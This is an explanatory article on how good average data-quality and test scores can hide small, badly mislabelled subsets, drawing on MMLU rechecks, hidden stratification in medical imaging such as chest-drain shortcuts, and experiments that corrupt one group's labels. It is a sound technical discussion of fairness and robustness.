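# How good average data quality can hide harmful subsets of training data

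## What does an average quality score leave out?

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, called training data. People often judge the quality of those data by one figure for the whole collection, such as the share of records with a wrong label. A low figure is mostly good news, but because it is an average, a couple of thousand records out of a hundred thousand can be mostly wrong and barely change it. If those records all concern one kind of patient, customer or question, the model may learn to fail on that kind while doing well on everything else.

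### How examples become behaviour

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. For each example, training compares the model's output with the recorded answer and changes the weights slightly to shrink the gap. The loss, which training reduces, is usually an average of these gaps over the examples. For a classifier that reads chest X-rays, an example is an image with a label such as "pneumonia". Training doesn't check whether the label is correct, so a wrong label pulls the weights towards the wrong answer.

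Language models go through several rounds of training on different data. Olmo 3, a family of models led by the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers published the data for every round. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the sequence. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, code and academic papers. A shorter stage, midtraining, adds 100 billion tokens of selected material, much of it mathematics, code and question answering. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a far smaller set with a narrower purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, that set consists of prompts with example answers, about 2.27 million of them for the reasoning version of Olmo 3. Preference training then uses 200,000 pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same prompt,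 with one answer marked as accepted and the other as rejected. Olmo 3's method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on the pairs directly and needs no separate model to score the answers, as the overview *Large Language Models* (2026) explains. A last round of reinforcement learning, on roughly 100,000 prompts, rewards the model for its own good answers.

What counts as a bad record depends on the training stage. In pretraining, it is a page of false or harmful text. In fine-tuning, it is a poor example answer, and in preference training, it is a pair in which the worse answer is labeled as preferred. These labels don't always come from careful human raters. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introductory guide, lists Reddit upvotes and other AI systems among the sources. The share of bad records also depends on the size of the dataset. Two thousand bad records would make up 1% of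 Olmo 3's preference pairs, less than 0.1% of its fine-tuning examples, and a negligible share of its pretraining text.

### The weighted sum

A slice is a subset of a dataset whose members share a property. For example, the X-rays from one make of scanner form a slice, as do exam questions about virology. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses the word in this sense and points out that important slices are often hidden because nobody recorded the shared property. Aggregate quality is a single figure for the whole dataset, such as its overall error rate.

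Suppose the slices do not overlap and together cover every record. Write p_g for the share of records that fall in slice g, and e_g for the error rate inside that slice. The overall error rate e is then

e = Σ p_g × e_g

with the sum running over all the slices. A slice contributes p_g × e_g to the total and can never contribute more than p_g. One that holds a thousandth of the records, every one of them wrong, adds a tenth of a percentage point.

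Given an overall error rate e, the formula also gives the highest possible error rate inside a slice, which is e divided by p_g, capped at 100%. If e is 2%, a slice that holds half the data can have an error rate of at most 4%, and one that holds a tenth can have at most 20%. A slice with 2% of the records or fewer can be entirely wrong, so a good average limits the errors in large slices but guarantees nothing about slices this small.

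A harmful subset should be measured by its share of what the model sees during training, which may differ from its share of the raw collection. One illustrative scheme from Ettinger and colleagues drops web text that a quality classifier ranks in the bottom 40% and includes the top 5% seven times. The model would then see a false page seven times if the classifier ranked it in the top 5%.

MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that developers use to compare language models, shows how an average can hide a bad subset. It is test data, not training data, but the arithmetic is the same. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) reports an expert recheck of 100 questions in each of the exam's 57 subjects. Weighted by subject size, the results give an estimated 6.49% of questions with flaws. The experts found no flaws in nine subjects, but in virology they found 57 flawed questions, 33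 of which had a wrong answer in the key. Virology supplies only 166 of the exam's 14,042 questions, so it adds about 0.67 percentage points to the overall rate. Professional law had 18 flawed questions in its sample, but it supplies 1,534 questions and adds almost 2 points. Someone trying to lower the overall rate would sensibly start with law, and could report good progress while more than half of the virology questions remained flawed.

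### Two datasets with the same score

Two hypothetical datasets have 100,000 records each. Dataset A has 2% wrong labels, spread evenly. Dataset B also has 2% wrong labels overall, but the rate is 1% in 98,000 records and 51% in the other 2,000.

| | Records | Wrong labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A, all records | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2% |
| Dataset A, the 2,000 cases | 2,000 | about 40 | 2% |
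| Dataset B, all records | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2% |
| Dataset B, the other records | 98,000 | 980 | 1% |
| Dataset B, the 2,000 cases | 2,000 | 1,020 | 51% |

Dataset A and Dataset B look the same in a quality report that gives only the overall rate. But for the 2,000 cases, Dataset A has 1,960 right answers and 40 wrong ones, which is plenty for a model to learn from, while Dataset B has 980 right and 1,020 wrong.

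The effect of those 1,020 on a model would depend on how they are wrong. Wrong labels in a dataset are called label noise wherever they fall, and label bias when they fall systematically on one group and in one direction. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) traces such systematic errors to a particular group, annotator, tool or protocol. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (Stanley, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) mentions mundane causes such as a poor scanner in an under-resourced clinic, a less experienced radiologist at a hospital that serves one community, and a language model that extracts diagnoses from written reports and makes mistakes in some of the languages.

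The first thing an average quality score leaves out is bias. Suppose the 2,000 cases are scans of people who all have a disease, and an automatic labelling tool missed it in 1,020 of them. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) formalises this process as flipping each positive label in one group to negative with a fixed probability (here it would be 0.51) and never flipping a negative label. A model that can recognise the slice and fits its labels closely will give each of these patients a 49% probability of disease. With a cut-off at 50%, it will classify all 2,000 as healthy, even though only 51% of their labels were wrong. The same model trained on Dataset A would put the probability at 98% and get all 2,000 right.

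Scattered errors do much less damage. If there were ten possible diagnoses instead of two, and the 1,020 wrong labels were spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, the right diagnosis would still be by far the most common label, with 49% of the total against under 6% for each wrong one. Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021), in *Label noise in segmentation networks*, found a similar pattern with real images. When they added artificial errors to the outlines of brain tumours on MRI scans, their networks were robust or fairly robust to unbiased errors but sensitive to biased ones.

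The prediction also stays correct if the model cannot distinguish the 2,000 scans from other scans of the same disease. It then cannot treat them as a separate kind, and the much larger number of right labels outweighs the wrong ones.

### Bad data, scarce data and poor performance

Three problems with a particular kind of case are easy to confuse. The records of that kind may be bad, as in Dataset B. There may be few of them, and even a dataset with perfect labels might contain only 20. Or the trained model may perform poorly on such cases, for whatever reason. Checking labels reveals bad data and counting records reveals scarce data, but finding poor performance requires testing the model on those cases.

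Eyuboglu and colleagues note that a rare slice of the data hardly affects the loss during training, so a model may never learn to classify it, even if its labels are clean. They also describe how a model can perform poorly without wrong labels or a rare disease or subject. Some models appeared to tell a person's sex from a photograph of the iris, but later work suggested that they may have relied on mascara. Such a model will probably do badly on women who don't wear mascara, even if all the labels are correct and the dataset has many photographs of women.

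Distinguishing these conditions is useful in practice because their remedies differ. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) split a group's expected error into variance, noise and bias. Variance comes from having too few samples, and more samples reduce it. Noise is what the recorded inputs can't predict, and only measuring something new about each case can reduce it. Bias means that the type of model is too rigid to fit the group, which calls for a different model. "Noise" and "bias" here don't mean what they mean in "label noise" and "label bias", and the paper doesn't address correcting historically biased labels. Chen and colleagues found that as the number of samples n grows, a group's error tends to fall along a curve of the form αn^(−β) + δ, where δ is a floor that more samples won't lower.

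None of those three remedies fixes mislabelled records. Collecting ten times as many scans for Dataset B through the same labelling tool would produce ten times as many wrong labels, at the same 51%, so somebody has to relabel the scans. Relabelling does not help a kind of case that has only 20 records, all of them perfect.

### The second average

Developers test a trained model on cases held back from training, and the result is usually another average. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model classifies correctly. The true positive rate, also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of truly positive cases that the model identifies as positive. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0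 is a perfect ranking.

Accuracy, true positive rate and AUC can differ sharply on the same failure. Suppose the model from the biased version of Dataset B is tested on 100,000 new cases with the same mix and correct labels. Of these people, 10,000 have the disease, including all 2,000 in the slice, and the model misses everyone in the slice but is right about everyone else. Its accuracy is 98%. Its true positive rate is 80%, because the slice makes up a fifth of the positive cases but only a fiftieth of the total. Its AUC can still be a perfect 1.0, because the model scores the slice at 49% and healthy people at about 1%, so every sick person ranks above every healthy one. Lowering the cut-off to 30% would catch all 2,000 cases, but someone would first have to know that the model was missing them. Equal accuracy across groups is not enough either, because one group's errors may be missed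 cases and another's false alarms, as *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness* (2026) illustrates.

Real test scores can hide gaps like this. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a model whose AUC for collapsed lung was 0.87 overall but 0.77 for patients without a chest drain. Breaking results down by recorded groups may not be enough to find such gaps. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), the accuracy of a model for enlarged hearts ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across recorded groups, and from 0.61 to 0.92 across groups found by a search method. Part of the wider spread may only reflect how common the condition was in each of the discovered groups, which varied from 8% to 61%.

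Averages can also mislead someone choosing between models. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 chest X-ray models on four image collections and tested them on a fifth. Models with higher accuracy on the familiar collections generally had higher accuracy on the new one, with a correlation of 0.86. But on a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 new images, the correlation was −0.60, so models with higher accuracy on the familiar collections tended to do worse. The subset is not typical, because an algorithm had searched for images with that property. However, random subsets kept the positive correlation, so chance is unlikely to explain such a large exception. Public rankings of language models seldom help because they rarely report results by slice, according to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge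 in Large Language Models* (2026).

Average data quality and average test accuracy are often not independent, because developers commonly split one labelled collection into a training set and a test set, and the same labelling errors appear in both. Suppose the model from Dataset B is scored against test labels from the tool that missed the disease. Its answers match 99% of the labels outside the slice. Inside the slice it classifies everyone as healthy, which matches 51% of the labels, so its measured accuracy is 98.04%. A model that was right about every patient would match only 49% of the labels in the slice and score 98.00%, so the test would rank it below the model from Dataset B.

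A similar problem affected MMLU's virology questions. Meta's Llama 3.1 (405B) scored 0.57 and ranked sixteenth on all the virology questions that Gema and colleagues rechecked. When they dropped the flawed questions, it scored 0.93 and tied for first.

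## What did medical imaging studies find beneath good average results?

Medical images are good for finding bad subsets because a specialist can recheck what each image shows. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, who reported the gap for collapsed lungs, found that several models with good average results did much worse on some kinds of case. They call the problem hidden stratification. A class such as "lung cancer" contains unlabelled subclasses, such as solid and partly solid tumours, and a model may do much worse on one of them than on the class as a whole.

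The researchers expected that a model could do badly on a subclass for any of four reasons: the subclass is rare, its labels are wrong, its visible signs are subtle, or the model relies on a misleading correlate. A misleading correlate is something that often accompanies the right answer in the data without being part of it. Only wrong labels are bad data in the strict sense. Most of the study's medical examples involve more than one of these causes, so it takes some work to separate out what they show about bad data.

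### Three ways to find a weak subclass

In schema completion, an expert lists the subclasses in advance, labels the test cases accordingly and scores the model on each subclass. The team used this method on hip X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, where a radiologist sorted 643 fractures by location and appearance. They also used it on MURA, a public collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", and on CIFAR-100, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in 20 broad classes, each with five equally common subclasses. The method can't measure performance on a subclass the expert didn't think of, and labelling every possible subclass would take far too long.

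Error auditing starts from the model's mistakes. The team used a public model trained on ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. A radiologist reviewed the model's false alarms and missed cases, and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain. Auditing doesn't require a list of subclasses, but the auditor has to spot patterns by eye and can easily overlook a rare one.

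Clustering automates part of that search. For each image, the team took the numbers that the model computes just before its final answer. They then used k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points, to divide each class into two to five clusters, and looked for pairs of clusters with very different error rates. For collapsed lung, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had a drain, against 84% in the low-error cluster, so a person comparing the two would probably notice the drains. In MURA, the method failed to separate out images of worn joints, which made up 12% of one cluster and 8% of the other, although the model did badly on them. The method was an early form of slice discovery, the automatic search for coherent groups of cases on which a model fails.

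The table gives the study's main results, with the likely causes of each.

| Kind of case | Prevalence in its class | Score on these cases | Score on the whole class | Likely causes | Evidence about bad data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle hip fractures | 6% | Sensitivity 0.900 | 0.981 | Subtle signs, rarity | No |
| Hip fractures through the neck of the thigh bone | 13% | Sensitivity 0.911 | 0.981 | Rarity | No |
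| Worn joints in MURA | 43% | AUC 0.76 | 0.91 | Wrong labels, subtle signs | Partly |
| Collapsed lungs without a drain | 20% | AUC 0.77 | 0.87 | Misleading correlate, wrong labels, subtle signs | Partly |
| Mountain photographs, a quarter of them mislabelled on purpose | 20% | Accuracy 0.73 | 0.82 | Wrong labels | Yes |

### Wrong labels

The photographs are the clearest evidence, because the team could corrupt the labels without changing anything else. They gave a random wrong label to a quarter of the training images in one subclass. Each subclass is a hundredth of the dataset, so this raises the overall share of wrong labels by only a quarter of a percentage point. When the team mislabeled mountains, accuracy on mountains fell from 90% to 73%, while accuracy on the broad class that contains them fell from 87% to 82%. When they mislabeled dolphins, accuracy on dolphins fell by only 5 points,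 from 78% to 73%. The team tested only two subclasses, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Large gaps can also occur without wrong labels. Before the team corrupted any data, the worst subclass in a broad class could score more than 30 points below the class as a whole, even though all the subclasses were equally common. When the team assigned images to subclasses at random, the variation between subclasses shrank by 66% on average, so most of the original variation was not due to chance.

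Public medical collections contain far more errors than that experiment introduced. Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, reviewed about 700 images each from ChestX-ray14 and MURA. For most conditions in ChestX-ray14, the share of positive labels that were correct was 10% to 30% lower than its documentation reported. In *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2020), three doctors judged whether images were normal or abnormal. They agreed with 65% to 84% of the ChestX-ray14 labels they saw, and with 61% to 77% of those in CheXpert, a similar collection from Stanford. Some of this disagreement is about definitions, because "no finding" in these collections doesn't always mean a normal X-ray. Individual readers can also be wrong. Google Research's *Developing Deep Learning Models for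 Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* shows a collapsed lung that individual radiologists missed but a panel identified.

Many of the errors arise because software extracts the labels from radiologists' written reports. Jang and colleagues point out that when a report describes an abnormal X-ray as having "no interval change" since the last one, the software can label it "no finding". They also flipped labels at random before training. Models trained on the two public collections didn't get significantly worse until 32% of the labels were flipped, whereas a model trained on X-rays that a specialist had checked against CT scans got worse at 2%. They attribute this to the public labels already being so noisy that a little more noise made no visible difference. They trained only one model at each noise level, so the exact thresholds are unreliable, but the result suggests that a model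 can tolerate extra label noise without its training data being good.

Radiologists assigned MURA's labels directly during their normal work, and these labels were better overall. They labeled 92% of fractures and 85% of metal implants as abnormal, but only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease (ordinary wear of the joints), which is an example of label bias. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists often leave out findings that don't matter to the patient's care, so they think the model's poor results on worn joints are unlikely to harm anyone.

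It's hard to say how much of that poor performance the labels caused, since worn joints also look more like normal ones. Metal implants were rarer than fractures and had less accurate labels, yet the model's AUC on them was 0.98, presumably because metal stands out on an X-ray. A conspicuous feature can evidently make up for quite a few wrong labels. Separating the two causes for worn joints would require retraining the model on corrected labels, or deliberately mislabeling one group of images, as later studies did with mammograms. The labels are still a likely cause, because systematic errors usually do more damage than random ones, as Oakden-Rayner (2021) also notes in *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*.

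### Rare and subtle cases with good labels

The hip fracture results provide little evidence about bad data, because the labels were unusually reliable. In the hospital's validation set, surgery had confirmed 91% of the fractures. The model still missed about one in ten subtle fractures, compared with one in fifty fractures overall.

Rarity doesn't fully explain these misses. The rarest location, just below the hip joint's bony prominences, had only 29 fractures, but the model caught 96% of them. It did worse on fractures through the neck of the thigh bone, of which there were 81. Rarity clearly mattered in the photographs, where the team could vary it alone. Removing three quarters of the training images of mountains cut accuracy on them by 19 points, and doing the same to dolphins cut it by 14. Mislabelling a quarter of the images did nearly as much harm as removing three quarters for mountains,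 but much less for dolphins.

A later audit, *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022), found a weakness in the hip model that the list of fracture types had not revealed. The researchers tested the model on 200 X-rays with a fracture and 200 without. Its AUC was 0.994, against 0.969 for five radiologists, and it had higher sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy hips it correctly cleared) than any of the 13 doctors tested. Breakdowns by age, sex and fracture type showed nothing obviously wrong, although the radiologists did better than the model on one type, subtle fractures.

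A radiologist then looked at the model's ten errors. Three came from a group of only six X-rays of abnormal bones, which showed either Paget's disease (a disorder of bone growth) or a badly deformed hip. The error rate was 50% on those six X-rays, compared with 2.5% overall. Six cases are too few to estimate the true rate precisely (the 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 88%), but even the low end is well above the average. The audit was meant to find possible problems, which a larger test could then measure. The model also missed one fracture so badly displaced that a doctor would easily spot it. In the University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022), Oakden-Rayner said that only the audit had detected these risks.

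The audit also found a serious problem unrelated to any subclass. On 81 X-rays from Stanford, the model's AUC stayed high at 0.980, but its sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75.0%. Like the model from Dataset B, it ranked cases well but had the wrong cut-off. The researchers had to lower the cut-off from 0.62 to 0.0001 to get sensitivity back above 95%.

*When AI and Experts Agree on Error* reports 823 images of skin lesions that every tested model got wrong, when chance would produce at most three. The images may be ambiguous and therefore hard for any model, but the tested models also shared training data, so a flaw in that data could explain the errors too.

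### The chest drain

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. The usual treatment is a drain, a tube that lets the air out, so a drain on an X-ray usually means that a doctor has already found the problem. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the ChestX-ray14 test images had a drain, so a model could score well on average by learning to recognise the tube. The model tested had an AUC of 0.94 for cases with a drain, but it was worse at finding pneumothorax in untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis.

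Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon point out in *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification* that a cancer detector could match doctors on average while missing a rare, aggressive type that doctors mostly catch. They propose agreeing on a short list of "subsets of concern" for each medical task and requiring separate results for each subset. For a pneumothorax detector, the list would include patients without a chest drain.

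A picture of a treated pneumothorax is correctly labelled "pneumothorax", so the drain in it is not bad data, just as the mascara in the iris photographs was not. Correcting labels elsewhere in the collection would leave the association between drains and the diagnosis in place.

However, the labels were also less accurate for untreated patients. In Oakden-Rayner's review, only 60% of the pneumothorax labels on images without a drain were correct, and the hidden stratification study gives the same figure, against 90% with a drain. The study describes adding labels for drains, but not correcting the pneumothorax labels used to score the model. If the 40% of untreated cases that were wrongly labelled looked like ordinary negative images, a perfect model would rank them no better than chance, and its measured AUC would be about 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.80. For cases with a drain, the same calculation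 gives 0.95. The actual model scored 0.77 without a drain and 0.94 with one, so errors in the test labels could explain much of the gap. The study's numbers are also slightly inconsistent. With 80% of cases at 0.94 and 20% at 0.77, the overall AUC should be about 0.91 if the negative images were the same throughout, but the study reports 0.87.

Still, more recent work suggests that the reliance on chest drains is real. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) tested general-purpose medical image models on small collapsed lungs. The study first trained only a simple classifier on top of each model. Most of the models did well when a drain was present, and all of them did no better than guessing when it wasn't. They also outlined the collapsed area badly, with or without a drain. This is fairly strong evidence that they were detecting the drain, since they could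 classify the treated cases without being able to locate the collapse.

*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) found a weaker effect in a model trained on X-rays paired with text. Among ChestX-ray14 images without a pneumothorax, those with a drain got higher pneumothorax scores than those without one, but still below 0.25. Images with a pneumothorax scored between 0.35 and 0.41, with or without a drain. The same association appears in written records. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) found that "tube" and "pigtail" (a type of small drain) were among the ten words in clinical notes that best predicted a pneumothorax label.

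Repeating the test requires knowing which X-rays show drains. Neither ChestX-ray14 nor CheXpert came with drain labels, and the later NEATX annotations for ChestX-ray14 cover drains only in images with a pneumothorax, according to *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025). Researchers therefore train a second model to detect drains, but its errors can blur the comparison between X-rays with and without them. The detector in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) was right on 97.1% of its test images. The one in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) had an AUC of 0.84 on 60 images, and the researchers discarded every X-ray for which its prediction was uncertain.

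A misleading correlation can also affect a whole dataset. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* describes a collection of 11,223 retinal photographs in which every image of diabetic eye disease came from a source with wider image files. A rule based only on width in pixels could separate the diabetic images from the rest with two errors. Reviewing the diagnoses would not have revealed this, because the problem was the source of the images.

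### A model without the gap

One commercial model detected pneumothorax as well in patients without a chest drain as it did overall. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested Annalise CXR, a product trained to detect 124 findings on chest X-rays, on 2,557 examinations. Its AUC for simple pneumothorax (one that has not pushed the heart and windpipe aside) was 0.981 overall and 0.986 for patients without a drain. For tension pneumothorax, the more dangerous form, it was 0.997 overall and 0.998 for patients without a drain.

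The researchers also tested the model on patients without fractures, patients without air under the skin, and patients who were not upright. They decided in advance that a drop of more than 0.05 in AUC would matter clinically. The largest drop in any subgroup was 0.013, for simple pneumothorax in patients who were not upright.

Seah and colleagues credit the detailed training labels. Drains were among the 124 labeled findings, so training rewarded the model for distinguishing a drain from a collapsed lung. Body position, the only tested property without its own training label, produced the largest drop, which fits this explanation. But a collapsed lung is also harder to see when a patient is lying down. The researchers didn't train a second version without the extra labels, so the study can't show that the labels made the difference.

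Better test labels may account for some of the contrast with the earlier result. Three chest radiologists judged each examination, with access to the patient's other scans and reports, whereas many of the untreated cases in ChestX-ray14 were probably not pneumothorax. The subgroup calculation also affects the comparison. To get the figure for patients without a drain, Seah and colleagues removed everyone with a drain, including roughly 170 people who had no pneumothorax. A model that relies on drains is most likely to raise false alarms on those people, so leaving them out may explain why the AUC went up slightly.

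Annalise.ai, which sells the model, funded the study, and nine of the eleven authors worked for the company or were on secondment to it. One of the nine was also among the three radiologists who set the correct answers. Oakden-Rayner was one of the two authors with no declared interest, which is some reassurance that the test addressed the original criticism properly. However, the test images came from the same population as the training data, and only 65 patients had a simple pneumothorax without a drain. The hip model lost sensitivity at Stanford, which is a good reason to repeat the subgroup tests at a hospital that had no part in the training, using the cut-off that doctors would use in practice.

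## When does mislabelling in one group harm only that group?

Wrong labels in one group mostly harm that group alone if a model can recognise the group from its input and the group is a small part of the data. If the model can't recognise the group, correct labels from everyone else dilute the wrong ones, and any remaining harm affects every group. Ordinary datasets seldom show this clearly because their wrong labels occur alongside other problems, as with the worn joints in MURA. Researchers have therefore deliberately corrupted one group's labels and measured the effect.

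### One rule or two

A classifier estimates the probability of a label y from an input x. If every case belongs to some group a, that probability is a weighted sum over the groups:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, a) × p(a | x)

The first factor is the probability of the label for such an input in group a. The second is the probability that the case belongs to group a, given the input. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) calls this second factor subgroup separability, meaning how well a model can tell from the input alone which group a case belongs to.

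In Dataset B, a model that recognised the slice missed everyone in it, because just over half of their labels were wrong. Suppose instead that a labelling tool misses only 30% of the diseased patients in one group, and that group contains a tenth of all diseased patients. If the model can learn a separate rule for the group, it gives the group's patients with obvious signs of disease about a 70% probability of having it. If it has to use one rule for everyone, it gives them about 97%, because only 3% of all diseased patients have a wrong label.

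With a cut-off at 50%, the model catches the obvious cases under either rule, but it may miss borderline ones. A patient whose true probability of disease is 60% gets 42% under the separate rule (0.6 × 0.7) and 58% under the shared one. An error rate well below half can therefore cause missed diagnoses in a recognisable group. A shared rule can dilute the errors only so far. If the group supplied 80% of the diseased patients and the tool missed 70% of those, 56% of all diseased patients would be mislabelled, and the shared rule would miss even obvious cases in every group.

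Comparing groups can't reveal harm that falls on all of them equally. In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) studied what happens when doctors test one group less often and untested patients count as healthy. They showed that if two groups have the same mix of inputs and the same risk for any given input, undertesting one group creates no gap in how well a model ranks patients within each group. The model may still be worse for both groups than if every patient had been tested.

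Researchers usually measure separability by training a second classifier to predict the group and reporting its AUC. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023) reports values from 0.642 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.986 for sex in chest X-rays. The mechanism requires only a property that the model can detect, so it may also be relevant to language models that misbehave in just one context.

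### Eleven pairs of groups

Jones and colleagues also ran the mislabelling experiment that the primer reports. They divided five public datasets by sex, age, race or skin tone, which gave eleven pairs of groups. In one group of each pair, they changed 25% of the positive labels to negative. They trained ten models on the corrupted labels and ten on the original ones, then compared the models' accuracy on uncorrupted test cases.

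Where the separability AUC was below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly in either group. Where it was higher, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy and the other group was mostly unharmed. The exception was in MIMIC, a large chest X-ray collection, where mislabelling women also reduced accuracy for men. The researchers think this happened because the model learned separate rules for men and women, which left it with less data for the men's rule.

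These results are weaker evidence about separability than they appear, because the type of image could explain part of the difference. All six chest X-ray pairs were above 0.9, and all five pairs from skin and retinal photographs were below it. The amount of corruption also varied. Going by the published group sizes and disease rates, wrong labels made up 3.5% to 14% of all labels in the chest X-ray experiments and 0.8% to 4.5% in the others.

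Accuracy is also less sensitive to missed disease when disease is rare. In CheXpert, 91% of the images of women are positive, so a model that missed an extra quarter of those positives would lose 23 percentage points of accuracy on women. It would lose only 3 points in HAM10000, a collection of skin images, where 12% of the images of women are positive. Some harm at low separability may therefore have lowered accuracy too little to be detected.

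A further test supports the mechanism more directly. The researchers froze each trained network and retrained only its last layer to predict the group. Networks trained on corrupted labels had encoded more information about the group when the images contained more of it. Networks trained on the original labels showed no significant relationship between the two, so the wrong labels seem to have led the models to use information about the group.

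### A small group of mammograms

Stanley and colleagues compared recognisable and unrecognisable groups within one collection of 192,090 mammograms. Their models classified breast tissue as dense (grades C and D) or not dense, using radiologists' scale from A (mostly fatty) to D (mostly dense). Hologic scanners produced 89.0% of the images, GE 8.3% and Fujifilm 2.7%. A classifier could identify the maker perfectly (AUC 1.00). The team also split the images at random into three equal groups, which a classifier could not tell apart (AUC 0.50).

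In each experiment, the team relabelled 30% of one group's category C patients as not dense, trained a model on the resulting data, and tested it against the original labels. They used a validation set (data held back from training) to set the cut-off at a false positive rate of 10%, meaning that the model classified 10% of the validation images labelled "not dense" as dense.

With errors in the Fujifilm group, the true positive rate for Fujifilm images fell from 0.923 to 0.750. The rate fell only from 0.915 to 0.914 for Hologic images and from 0.914 to 0.907 for GE images. Fujifilm had 2,260 category C images, so 30% of them is 678, or roughly 0.35% of all the labels, assuming the relabelled patients had as many images each as the group's other category C patients. If the test set had the same mix as the whole collection, the overall true positive rate fell only from 0.915 to 0.909.

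The table gives the true positive rate for the mislabelled group in each experiment. The shares of wrong labels depend on the same assumption about images per patient.

| Mislabelled group | Share of images | Wrong labels as share of all labels | Rate before mislabelling | Rate with correct validation labels | Rate with mislabelled validation labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 0.35% | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
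| GE | 8.3% | 1.2% | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 12% | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |
| A random third | 33% | 4.5% | 0.916 | 0.910 | 0.826 |

The random third had about 13 times as many wrong labels as the Fujifilm group, yet with correct validation labels its true positive rate fell by less than a percentage point. The other two random groups barely changed either. In this experiment, whether the model could link the errors to a recognisable group mattered much more than the number of errors.

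The false positive rate for Fujifilm images also fell, from 0.069 to 0.013. The model was evidently giving lower scores to both dense and non-dense Fujifilm images, so a lower cut-off for that scanner alone would probably recover many of the missed cases. Stanley and colleagues found a matching shift inside the network, where the representations of dense images moved towards those of non-dense images, mainly in the mislabelled group.

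Hologic images were just as recognisable, but the group was so large that its labelling errors shifted the internal features of images from all three makers. The cut-off, which depends mostly on Hologic images, shifted with those features, so Hologic's own true positive rate barely fell. But GE's false positive rate rose from 0.170 to 0.228.

### Cut-offs set on wrong labels

Validation and test labels often contain the same errors as the training labels. When Stanley and colleagues put the same errors in the training and validation labels, Hologic's true positive rate fell to 0.518. The rates for Fujifilm and GE fell to 0.844 and 0.828, although their labels were correct.

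Most of this collapse occurs because the mislabelled images inflate the measured false positive rate. Relabelling 30% of Hologic's category C images as not dense adds about 23,000 dense images to the roughly 96,000 that really are not dense, so about 19% of the images labelled not dense are actually dense. A model that correctly classified all of these mislabelled images as dense would appear to have a false positive rate of at least 19%. To bring the measured rate down to 10%, the developer has to raise the cut-off until about half of the mislabelled images fall below it. About half of the correctly labelled category C images also fall below it, because they look the same. The measured false positive rate is then 10%, but the real rate for Hologic images is 1.2%.

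The 678 Fujifilm errors make up only 0.7% of the images labelled "not dense", so they barely move the cut-off. Wrong validation labels damage a shared cut-off mainly when there are many of them overall, but a few wrong training labels can be enough to harm a small group.

The exact figures may not hold in other settings. The team simulated the errors, which all went in one direction and affected 30% of category C patients in every experiment. It also assumed that the original labels were correct, although the boundary between B and C is a matter of judgement. Scanner makers are also easier to recognise than many groups of patients. The contrast between the Fujifilm group and the random third is more reliable than either result alone, because both experiments used the same images and the same error rate.

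### Measuring a gap with wrong labels

As with Dataset B, a test set with the same labelling errors as the training data can hide the harm those errors caused. In their 2026 segmentation study, Parikh and colleagues trained models to outline faces after shrinking some of the women's outlines but none of the men's. They scored each prediction by the area it shared with a reference outline, as a percentage of the area covered by either. The table shows the gap in scores between men and women when the reference outlines were correct and when they had the same errors as the training data.

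| Women's outlines shrunk | Gap measured on correct outlines | Gap measured on corrupted outlines |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 points | 11.4 points |
| 75% | 17.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 100% | 21.0 points | 2.6 points |

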